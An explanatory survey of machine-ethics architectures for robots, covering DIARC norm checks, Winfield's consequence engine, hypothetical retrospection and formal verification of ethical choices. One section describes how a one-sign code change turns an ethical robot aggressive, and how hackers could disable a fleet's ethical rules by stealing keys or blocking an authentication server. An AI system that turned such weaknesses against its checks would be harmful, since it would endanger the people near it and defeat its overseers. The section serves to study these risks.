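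Both tests appear in the later overview of DIARC. Before starting a selected action, the software checks that the action is not forbidden and would not lead to a forbidden state. It then checks the action's ordinary preconditions, and it follows a similar process for each action inside a script. While an action is running, separate monitors check the conditions that must continue to hold, and the software cancels the action if one fails. A designer could also use these monitors for norms, for example by making "nobody is in the way" a condition of moving the arm.

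### Keeping a record for later

While a script runs, the Action Manager works out which states the robot has passed through and stores the whole *execution trace*, including the points where it looked for alternatives or proposed an override.

The trace is meant to let the robot answer for what it did. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, explain that people who blame somebody consider whether the person caused the harm, whether they meant to, and what they could have done differently. The trace contains direct evidence about the last of these. After giving the painkiller, the robot could report that it had called the supervisor repeatedly and had found no permissible way to relieve the pain. The trace is less useful for harm nobody expected, because the Action Manager derives the robot's states from the conditions attached to its actions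 and can easily miss a side effect that no programmer wrote into those conditions.

In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) presented a first attempt at an action execution system that detects some norm violations while the robot acts and consults an ethical reasoner in dilemmas. The system also keeps track of states that might have violated norms, so that the robot can produce a justification. Scheutz and his colleagues wrote "some" themselves, and the qualification fits a state test that has to stop reasoning before it has found everything. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, by Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, describes the laboratory's work on the opposite case, in which a robot rejects an instruction and explains why.

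### Carrying a knife up behind someone

Both tests require someone to have specified the forbidden action or state in advance. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes a check for DIARC that compares the robot's plan with scenes in its memory. These scenes can come from the robot's own experience, instruction, or watching people.

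In one example, a person in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato. The robot looks for an object with a sharp edge and finds a knife. It is 95% confident that the knife has a sharp edge and certain that they are in a kitchen, and its rule that sharp-edged things in kitchens are for cutting has a strength of 0.8. Multiplying these values gives a confidence of 0.76 that the knife is suitable. The polite way to hand over a knife is to hold the blade and offer the handle, but this knife is dirty, so the robot picks it up by the handle. It now plans to approach the person from behind, holding the knife as an attacker would.

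The robot has no stored scene of anyone approaching a person with a knife in a kitchen. It therefore uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies by matching the relations in two situations, such as who approaches whom and with what. The program compares the plan with three scenes:

| Remembered scene | Similarity to the plan | Morally acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat | 0.4465 | No |
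| Someone surprises a person from behind with a bouquet of flowers | 0.4285 | Yes |
| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | 0.2910 | Yes |

The robot uses only the closest match, which here is the attack with the bat, so the plan fails and the robot looks for a way to change it. It adds a spoken warning before the approach and runs the comparison again. The hot saucepan is now the closest match, so the robot may proceed. If it had run out of changes to try, the procedure would have returned an error. This version has no override step.

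The result is sensible, and the robot reached it without a norm about knives. But the scene with the bat came out ahead of the scene with the flowers by only 0.018, and Sarathy and colleagues say the scores do not follow any particular scale. If the current scene had been described slightly differently, the flowers might have come first, and the robot would then have walked up silently with the knife. A check would be less sensitive to small differences if it considered all three scenes and gave more weight to the violent one, where an error would be worse. The example is a proof of concept with three scenes that its designers chose, and they list the amount of computation and managing a large memory among the unsolved problems.

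Sarathy and colleagues' check also covers how the action will look to the person nearby, which the other two tests leave out. The robot never intended to stab anyone, and the knife would have arrived safely with or without a warning. The robot gives the warning because a person who turned round and saw it might reasonably be frightened.

### Whom people blame

The moral reasoner has to decide when breaking a norm is better than obeying it, and one possible guide is what people expect of robots. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. In the scenario, four miners on a runaway train in a mine will die unless somebody switches it to a side rail, where it will kill a single miner. Participants read about either a human repairman or an advanced repair robot at the switch and judged the decision.

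People expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the human, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reviews this research, adds that robots received almost as much blame for refraining as for acting.

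This bears on step 4 of the action test, where a script fails unless the moral reasoner recommends an override. People blame a person less for doing nothing than for acting, but they make little or no such allowance for a robot. A designer who copied the standards people apply to each other might therefore build a robot that overrides its norms less often than people want. This evidence is only indirect for elder care, because participants read about deaths in a mine, while a household robot would mostly face smaller conflicts over things like medication. Blame also shows only how people judge the robot, and they may be wrong about what it should have done.

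Later results are mixed. Japanese participants have also judged a robot more negatively than a human for leaving the switch alone. But the same review describes work by Komatsu and colleagues in which judgments of moral wrongness didn't depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on whether it acted.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, returned to the mine with 1,002 adults in the United States. They asked whether switching the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it, and did not ask about blame. They also added two versions of the story that mention the company's engineers who programmed the robot:

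| Whom participants judged | Switching is permissible | Agent should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers, for programming the robot to switch | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Permissibility judgments were the same for the human and the robot. The robot scored 5.6 percentage points higher on what the agent should do, which is the direction Malle and colleagues had found, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.143). Mentioning the engineers had a larger effect, with support for switching 13.4 points lower for engineers who programmed a robot than for a robot described without them.

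The engineers are probably the better comparison for overrides, because a moral reasoner contains decisions that someone made in advance. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold such decisions to a stricter standard because the programmer had time to reflect. Still, nearly two thirds of participants wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice. The results support allowing some overrides, but less strongly than the 2015 experiments would suggest.

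Deciding which overrides those should be takes more than counting lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. A moral reasoner that only minimised deaths would save the two people instead.

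### DIARC and language models

DIARC's current documentation, the Tufts HRI Lab's *Class GoalManagerComponent*, uses the names Goal Manager and Action Manager for the same component, which still verifies that all goals and actions are acceptable. In *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols*, Scheutz and Krause (2026), from the same laboratory, connect DIARC to language models by offering its actions as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to call outside software. They argue that DIARC's explicit descriptions of its actions allow it to check and supervise the agents' interactions instead of merely passing messages along. The Action Manager could then test a language model's request to move a cup, like any other candidate action, before the robot's arm moved.

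This check can still go wrong if the robot has misunderstood which cup the person meant. People often rely on norms to make this clear. Someone at dinner who asks for "the glass" usually doesn't mean the one their neighbour is drinking from. The laboratory found that the language model GPT-3 struggled to pick out the right object consistently when doing so required norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) later introduced SNIC, a human-validated set of test cases that measures how well newer models do this.

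Scheutz has also patented a simulation-based check. According to Tufts Now, the system clones the robot's operating software and runs the behaviour there first. If the clone violates the norms, the system can replace the real robot's intended action or shut the robot down. A simulation could reveal that the locked bedroom door keeps the patient from reaching water in the kitchen, even if no one had written a rule about doors and water. This would require the simulated house to show the water's location correctly.

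## Winfield's consequence engine: simulating what each action would do

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a simulation-based check on real robots. They gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, in which it could try each possible next action and compare the results. They call this mechanism a *consequence engine*.

Until that year, Winfield had thought it impossible to build an ethical machine. He changed his mind after considering a simple case: seeing someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. You would probably stop them, and to do that you have to predict what will happen if you don't. Roboticists already had software for such predictions, because they routinely test a robot's program in a simulator before running it on the real machine. Winfield's team kept the simulator running while the robot worked.

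### What the engine does

The engine repeats four steps for as long as the robot is active:

1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. The engine simulates the robot carrying out one candidate action while everyone else keeps moving. The simulated robot runs a copy of the real controller, so it should react to obstacles as the real robot would.
3. An *action evaluator* scores how dangerous the result is for the robot and for each person.
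4. After the engine has done this for every candidate action, a separate *safety/ethical logic* applies its rule to the scores, and the robot's controller selects an action accordingly.

Arkin's governor checked an attack after the controller proposed it. The consequence engine instead compares all the robot's options before the controller chooses one, so it partly ranks actions and partly checks them. Because standing still is one of the options, the engine can detect when inaction would lead to harm.

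### The person and the hole

In the team's main example, a person is walking toward a hole that she hasn't seen. The robot has four possible actions. The evaluator scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (a fall into the hole), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
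| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

The rule is short:

- IF the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, THEN choose an action that is safe for the robot.
- ELSE choose the action that is least dangerous for the person.

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They are not all equal, so the second line applies and the robot chooses "ahead right", which has the lowest score. It therefore collides with the person deliberately, although it could have stayed safe by turning left or standing still.

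The rule resembles Asimov's first law. Every action in the table breaks that law to some degree, since the collision may hurt the person and the other three actions let her fall. The robot resolves this moral dilemma by choosing the least harmful action.

Winfield has also described the robot as choosing the action with the lowest combined score. Adding the two columns gives the same answer here, since "ahead right" totals 8 and every other action totals at least 10. The two methods would disagree if the robot could block the person only by falling into the hole itself, which would score 10 for the robot and 4 for her. A robot that added the scores would stand still and let her fall, because that totals 10 rather than 14, while a robot following the if-then rule would sacrifice itself.

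Putting the person's safety before the robot's seems right for a cheap robot, but the rule does this however small the difference in danger to the person. If one action scored 0 for her and another scored 1, the robot would accept any damage to itself to spare her an injury as minor as a stubbed toe. The scores also cover only physical danger, but a person may be frightened or angry after a robot rams her, even if she is unhurt.

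### How far ahead to look

The team used e-pucks, whose onboard computers were too weak for the simulator. It ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi, and a motion-capture system with cameras around the arena supplied the robots' positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started afresh every half second. Each simulation covered ten seconds, so the number of actions it could test was:

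600 × 0.5 s ÷ 10 s = 30

The robots that played people moved about 70 cm in ten seconds, so the engine could predict their paths that far ahead. Each candidate action was a movement to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. Some of the points were inside the hole.

A faster computer would let a robot simulate further ahead, but this would not always help. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a later study of the same kind of engine, explains that prediction errors grow with time. If a robot simulates far enough ahead, almost every action also leads to some danger, and the robot is paralysed because it has no safe option. The software in that study therefore adjusted the simulated time for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds, shortening it when it found danger.

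The study tested whether the engine could keep a robot out of other robots' way. An e-puck had to cross a corridor in which five others were moving about, and it counted as in danger whenever one came within 22 cm. Over 54 runs with each method on real robots, the results were:

| | Ordinary obstacle avoidance | Consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
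| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The engine made the robot much safer, but the journey took about 60% longer. Prediction was also unusually easy, because all the robots were of the same type and the engine had a copy of the program that controlled the other five. A robot in a hospital corridor would have no such program for predicting the people around it.

### One person in danger, then two

For the ethical trials, Winfield and colleagues marked out a virtual hole, 60 cm square, on the floor of an arena. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

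When the robot with the engine was alone, it steered around the hole every time. The team then sent the stand-in straight toward the hole. As soon as the engine predicted a fall, the robot left its own route and moved into the stand-in's path. In every run, the stand-in's obstacle avoidance made it swerve away in time, and the robot went back to its original task.

The engine simulated the stand-in as moving in a straight line at constant speed. The stand-in never moved exactly this way, but the engine corrected the error by predicting again every half second, and its predictions improved as the two robots got closer. The rescue also depended on the stand-in swerving by reflex, which someone looking at a phone might not do.

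The team next sent two stand-ins toward the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in about 14 runs, though it had never failed with only one stand-in.

The robot failed because the engine gave neither stand-in priority and kept no memory of its previous choice. The robot could set off toward one, then turn round half a second later because the other's score was slightly better. Winfield calls this dithering, and describes a run in which the robot could easily have reached one stand-in but let both fall. The robot succeeded in other runs because of random variation in where and when the robots started, which meant the engine sometimes detected one danger first. The robot then dealt with that stand-in and, if there was time, went on to the other.

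A rule for choosing between the two people would probably have prevented much of the dithering. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left it out because they thought it needed an ethical basis, not merely an engineering one. They are right that deciding whom to save is an ethical question. But having the robot stick with its choice is much less controversial, and even a coin toss at the start would be better than letting both people fall.

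The team called their robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in a formal sense. They had set out only to test the consequence engine, according to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot*. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the paper and did consider the robot ethical in a limited sense, because it implements a consequentialist theory.

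### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, developed the engine into an *Ethical Layer* that engineers could add to many existing robots. It has four modules. The generation module suggests alternatives to what the controller proposes, and the prediction module works out the outcome of each. The evaluation module scores these outcomes and can forbid an action or force the robot to take one. The interpretation module is meant to explain the choice to people, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not build it for their experiments.

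The evaluation module can also request more options from the generation module. For example, if the robot predicts that opening a door will hit someone, it could consider giving a warning first.

A robot can predict an action's results by simulating the action or by looking it up in a stored table of actions and their usual results. The table is quicker, but a simulation can give a correct answer in a new situation. Vanderelst and Winfield used a very simple simulation that moved everyone in straight lines.

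Their robots were two NAO humanoids, each about 60 cm tall, one of which played the human. Two small tables, A and B, served as destinations, and the experimenters could label either as dangerous. The "human" walked at about 3 cm per second and the ethical robot at about 8, which gave the robot time to intercept. Roughly once a second, the layer estimated which table the human was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then evaluated five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points along the human's expected path. If the two were going to come within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both would stop there.

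The layer scored each predicted outcome by the final distance d, in metres, between the robot or human and the dangerous table:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A high score is good here, unlike in the table for the hole. The 0.25 is the distance at which the score is exactly one half, and the 10 sets how steeply it rises around that point. Two examples are:

- d = 0.1 m: q = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.18
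- d = 0.5 m: q = 1 / (1 + e^−2.5) ≈ 0.92

The human counts as safe if its score is above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

The layer then adds the robot's score to the human's if the human is safe and has given no order. In all other cases it uses only the human's score. If the scores of the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best one, and otherwise it doesn't interfere.

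### Testing the order of Asimov's laws

Asimov's second law requires a robot to obey people unless this conflicts with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others. Vanderelst and Winfield tested these priorities in four experiments. In each, the robot started out with table B as its goal:

| Experiment | Dangerous table | What the human does | What the robot does |
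|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | Stands still | Goes to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | B | Stands still and orders the robot to B | Goes to B |
| 3. Human safety | A | Walks to A | Stops the human, then goes to B |
| 4. Human safety and obedience | A | Orders the robot to B and walks to A | Stops the human, then goes to B |

(In experiment 1 the safe table is A. One sentence of the paper names B by mistake.)

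The robot behaved as the laws require in all four experiments. In experiments 1 and 2, the human stands well away from the danger and scores about 1 whatever the robot does. Without an order, going to A scores about 1 + 1 = 2 and going to B about 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, so the layer redirects the robot to A. After an order, the robot's own score no longer counts, so going to either table scores about 1 and the layer lets the robot walk into danger.

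However, the score does not reward obedience. The order sets the robot's goal and switches off its self-protection, so nothing triggers the layer to intervene. If a fault then sent the robot to the wrong table, the layer would not detect the disobedience. The experiment therefore shows that an order can override self-preservation, but not that the layer enforces orders.

Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and made both tables dangerous. The robot headed for the slower of the two humans, which its designers had not foreseen. A sensible rescuer would first stop whoever was closer to danger and then try to reach the other.

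This happened because the layer scores the result of one action at a time. The robot can stop one person with that action, and the layer predicts that the other will reach a dangerous table. The total is therefore highest if it stops the person who is still farthest from danger. Suppose the robot could stop the slow walker 60 cm from a table and the fast walker 30 cm from one:

- Stop the slow walker: 0.97 + 0.08 = 1.05
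- Stop the fast walker: 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70

The 0.08 is the score of the person who reaches the table. The sum leaves out the possibility of stopping the fast walker and then the slow one, which might save both.

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that designers should use formal verification to look for such surprises. Winfield had already worked on a version of the consequence engine that a computer could check this way. Verification will find this fault only if someone thinks to check for it, for example by requiring that the robot help the person closest to danger first.

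### Turning an ethical robot into an aggressive one

Vanderelst and Winfield then showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) how easily someone could misuse the Ethical Layer. They based their experiments on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, but replaced the cups with two large buttons on the floor. One NAO played the human, who didn't know which button was correct, and the other played a robot assistant that did.

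The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. Its prediction module assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. The scores used the same formula as before, with d now measuring the distance from the wrong button. The earlier draft by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), also titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gives the three versions of the line of code that they changed. In the table, q_h is the human's score and q_r is the robot's own:

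| Version | Total score | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct one |
| Competitive | q_r | Goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The aggressive version differs only by a minus sign. Everything that lets the robot help then works equally well for doing harm, including its guess about where the human is going and its knowledge that the human will follow its advice.

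Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising", and it follows directly from the formula. But it depends on the Ethical Layer's ability to give the robot new goals, which some other checkers lack. Anyone who corrupts the layer can use that ability to make the robot pursue harmful goals. A governor that can only veto is less useful to an attacker. An attacker who reversed its verdicts could make it pass forbidden actions and block acceptable ones, but the planner would still have to propose the harmful actions.

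### Should anyone build such robots?

Vanderelst and Winfield identify three risks in the published paper. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. If users or technicians can adjust a robot's ethical settings, they could choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. The most serious risk is that hackers could change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. They conclude that these risks raise "serious doubts" about building explicit ethical decision-making into robots whose failures could kill people.

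They had been more optimistic two years earlier, when the 2016 draft advocated ethical robots provided that laws and regulations prevented their misuse. That August, in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield argued against the suggestion that people should stop building them. He thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that with driverless cars there might be no choice. He proposed making the ethics impossible to hack by requiring the robot to get a cryptographic "ticket" from a secure server before it could switch on its ethical functions.

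By February 2018, Winfield was no longer sure that the benefits outweighed the risks. He wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Winfield, 2018) that determined hackers could steal the keys. In the 2018 design, a robot that fails to authenticate with the server carries on without its ethical rules, so an attacker might disable them without stealing the keys, just by blocking the connection. The 2016 draft would have shut the robot down instead, which is safer for a robot in a shell game than for a car on a motorway.

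A robot without explicit ethics can still be misused. A driverless car, for example, has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid hitting them, and an attacker could exploit those predictions whether or not the car has ethical rules. The argument against explicit ethics is stronger for robots that would not otherwise need to model people's behaviour. Winfield's doubts concern only robots that reason about ethics, and he still thinks designers must make every robot as harmless as they can.

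Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She argues that, given the limits of current technology, keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence is more responsible than continuing to try to give it to them. This would rule out some of the uses that make a consequence engine attractive, such as caring for people. In mid-2025, Winfield knew of no ethical robots in real-world use. By March 2026 he was working on standards for ethics and transparency in robotics, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

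### Allowing for more than one outcome

All these robots predict a single outcome for each action, although people are hard to predict. The person walking toward the hole might notice it and stop, and then the robot would hit someone who was never going to fall. One remedy is to weight each outcome's danger score by the probability of that outcome. If she falls with probability p, standing still has an expected danger of 10p for her, while colliding has a danger of 4. The robot should then intervene only if p exceeds 0.4.

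This calculation requires a single scale for all harms and benefits, which many philosophers reject. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different procedure, *hypothetical retrospection*. You imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and ask whether you could still defend it given what you knew at the time. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this procedure into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023).

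In Hansson's example, you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend your choice, because you had an even chance of something much better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no good answer to the objection that you gave up that chance. So you should toss the coin.

The program generates an argument for each action from each of its possible outcomes. An argument for another action defeats it if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

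1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely than the other to violate that principle?

The second question prevents a reasonable decision from being faulted because it turned out badly. The program then chooses the action with the highest *acceptability*, the total probability of its undefeated outcomes.

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an imaginary university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the library's software can identify from other students' borrowing records which book would help. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student's probability of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. The chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 after a recommendation and 0.3 otherwise. There is also a 5% chance that the other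 students will find out that the software used their data.

If only the test matters, the program recommends the book. It still recommends it if discovery is as bad as passing is good, since the expected value is 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49. If discovery is five times as bad, the value falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.3, and the program makes no recommendation.

Calculating expected values would have given the same answers in all three cases. This happens whenever there is a single scale of value, because the answer to the second question is then always no, so no argument can defeat the action with the highest expected value. Hypothetical retrospection makes a difference only when the robot has several principles or values that it can't measure on one scale.

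Kolker and colleagues' last test includes such a conflict, between the value of passing and a ban on misusing personal data. Recommending the book always breaks the ban, so that action has an acceptability of 0. Arguments defeat the other action only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3 and the program does not recommend the book. The program would have made the same choice however much the book helped, because an action that is certain to break a ban scores 0 whenever an alternative does not break it. The ban therefore effectively takes priority in a case like this, although the program gives the two theories equal standing.

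The program has a related problem when it treats one value as immeasurably greater than another. If it ranks a holiday that far above apples, it would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday, as Kolker and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs someone to supply every possible outcome and its probability.

### From single actions to whole plans

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sequences of actions. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without her permission. In the simple version of the problem, his next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them will live, a 15% chance that only Hal will die, 15% that only Carla will die,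 and 10% that both will die.

If each death counts as −10, the expected values are:

- Steal now: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
- Wait one hour: 0.6 × (−10) = −6
- Wait two hours: (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) × (−10) = −8.4

If the check looked only one hour ahead, the options would appear almost equally bad. Looking two hours ahead shows that waiting is much worse, because Hal has only a 16% chance of surviving until the delivery. An absolute ban on stealing would still require him to wait. The people responsible for the system can rank one theory above the other. If they rank them equally, the planner compares whole plans by hypothetical retrospection.

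In a larger version with ten-minute steps over 200 minutes, the planner ranked Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing equally, and chose a plan that included stealing. Planning took about 70 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the half second that Winfield's engine had for each decision. But the planner used a small model with probabilities supplied by its designers, whereas Winfield's engine had to simulate moving robots. A robot that combined the two methods could consider stopping the fast walker first and then the slow one, but it would have to simulate many more possible futures in the same half second.

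## Formal verification: proving that the robot picks the least bad option

Vanderelst and Winfield discovered only by running their robot that it would help the slower of two people. Experiments reveal such faults only in the situations someone tries. *Formal verification* uses logic to prove that a program has a stated property in every situation its model allows. From 2013, the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, applied it to machines that face moral dilemmas. They hoped the proofs would help regulators decide whether to certify an autonomous aircraft. Because every option may break a norm, they tried to prove that the aircraft would choose the least bad one.

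### Checking every run of a program

Dennis and Fisher write the robot's high-level decisions as a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) program. The robot's beliefs are its possibly wrong information about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies plans, each with an event that triggers it, a condition on the robot's beliefs and a list of steps. The robot repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, selects a plan whose condition holds and carries out a step.

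*Model checking* automatically examines every possible run of such a program. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, gives a small example with two rules. If the agent believes there is an obstacle, it should stop, and if it believes there is a path, it should follow it. This gives four cases:

| Beliefs | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | Neither |
| Obstacle, no path | Stop |
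| No obstacle, path | Follow the path |
| Obstacle, path | Both |

Suppose the designer wants to prove that the agent always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. In the last case both rules apply. If the program uses the first rule that fits, the property holds only if the rule about stopping comes first. A tester who never put an obstacle on a path would not notice that the rules were in the wrong order, but a model checker tries all four cases. After each run it goes back to the last point where information arrived, supplies different information and continues from there. If the property fails, the model checker reports a run that violates it.

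The proof covers only the step from the robot's beliefs to its decisions. If the camera misses an obstacle, the robot can hit it even though the proof is correct.

### Ranking an aircraft's emergency plans

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed a BDI agent for an uncrewed aircraft. Its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, the legal code for pilots, and its designers assume that these plans are ethical. The agent compares plans on ethical grounds only when no ordinary plan applies or the ones it has tried have failed. It then gets new options from a separate route planner, which labels each option with the principles it might violate. In the prototype, hand-written code for each scenario stood in for this planner.

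The designers rank the principles by how bad it is to violate them. The ranking depends on the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but could hit somebody when the aircraft is on the ground. When comparing two plans, the agent prefers the one whose most serious violation has the lower rank. If the ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If those numbers are equal too, it moves down to the next rank.

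Arkin's governor always had the option of holding fire, but an aircraft that is running out of fuel has to land somewhere. In one scenario, the agent receives a low-fuel warning and can't find a safe landing site. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the rule against flying below 500 feet (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
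| Field with people in it | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it is the only one with a violation of rank 5. The other two each have one violation of rank 4. The next most serious violation has rank 3 for the field with power lines and rank 2 for the road, so the aircraft lands on the road.

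Adding up the ranks would also favour the road, with a total of 6 against 7 for the people and 10 for the power lines. But if the road were unavailable, an agent that added up ranks would land among the people, while one that used the ranked comparison would choose the power lines, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a risk to people.

The drawback is that the agent considers only whether a plan might violate a principle, not how likely or serious the violation would be. It would therefore choose a plan that is certain to damage a power line, even one that supplies a hospital, over a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody.

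### What the aircraft proof covers

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then has three options. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting another aircraft (rank 4). Making an emergency landing risks hitting aircraft (rank 4) and objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2). The agent turns left, and if this fails too, it returns to base.

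The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. For each of the four principles, the team verified that if the agent's chosen plan violates that principle, every other plan it hasn't yet tried violates a principle at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the program.

These four properties do not quite prove that the agent picks the least bad plan. Returning to base and landing both risk a collision with another aircraft, so an agent that wrongly tried the emergency landing first would still satisfy all four. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can prove that the agent always makes the best choice. Their fuller account, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), reports a proof that the agent chooses the most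 ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The agent therefore carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only if it has no ethical plan, and then takes the least unethical one.

The agent's beliefs include the planner's labels. If the planner overlooked the people in the field, its only label for that landing site would be the 500-foot rule. The aircraft would then land there, and this would not contradict the proof.

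The proof also doesn't test whether the ranking is right. The 2013 paper contains an accidental example of this. In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left and damage itself and the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a member of staff, or continue toward an aircraft with people on board. The text treats hitting the other aircraft as the worst violation, but the printed program lists the ranks in reverse order. This is probably a misprint, since the agent turned left as intended. An agent with the printed ranks would have continued toward the other aircraft, and a model checker could still have proved that it chose the least bad option according to its ranking.

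### A filter for the robot at the hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates each candidate action before the robot moves. The original was in Python, but the model checker needed Java, so they wrote a new version.

The designer lists the parties in order of precedence, here humans first and then the robot. Each outcome also has a severity, such as 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. For a party h and an action a, let S(h, a) be the total severity of the outcomes that the simulation predicts for h. From a set of actions A, the filter keeps those with the lowest total:

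K(h, A) = {a in A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, b) for every b in A}

The engine first filters all the actions for the humans, then filters the remaining ones for the robot:

final set = K(robot, K(human, A))

The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The second filter chooses only among actions that passed the first, so no benefit to the robot can justify extra harm to a human. But harms to different humans add up, because the designers wanted to minimise the number of people hurt. With the severities above, the robot would cause two collisions (8) to prevent one fall (10), but it would let one person fall to avoid three collisions (12). The aircraft agent never lets lesser violations outweigh a more serious one, however many there are. If a fall could kill and a collision only bruises, the aircraft agent's method works better here, unless the designer makes the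 gap between the two severities much larger.

The team checked the engine on its own, without any simulated world. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. This makes 16 yes-or-no facts and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, all of which the model checker explored. Two of the properties it proved were:

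- If the engine selects an action and predicts that the human will fall, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If the engine selects an action and predicts that the robot will fall, then every other action makes the human fall, makes the human collide or makes the robot fall.

These properties confirm that the engine follows the intended priorities. The first would fail if three people could each have a collision, because the engine would then accept one fall to avoid three collisions. The test did not include this case because each outcome could occur only once per action.

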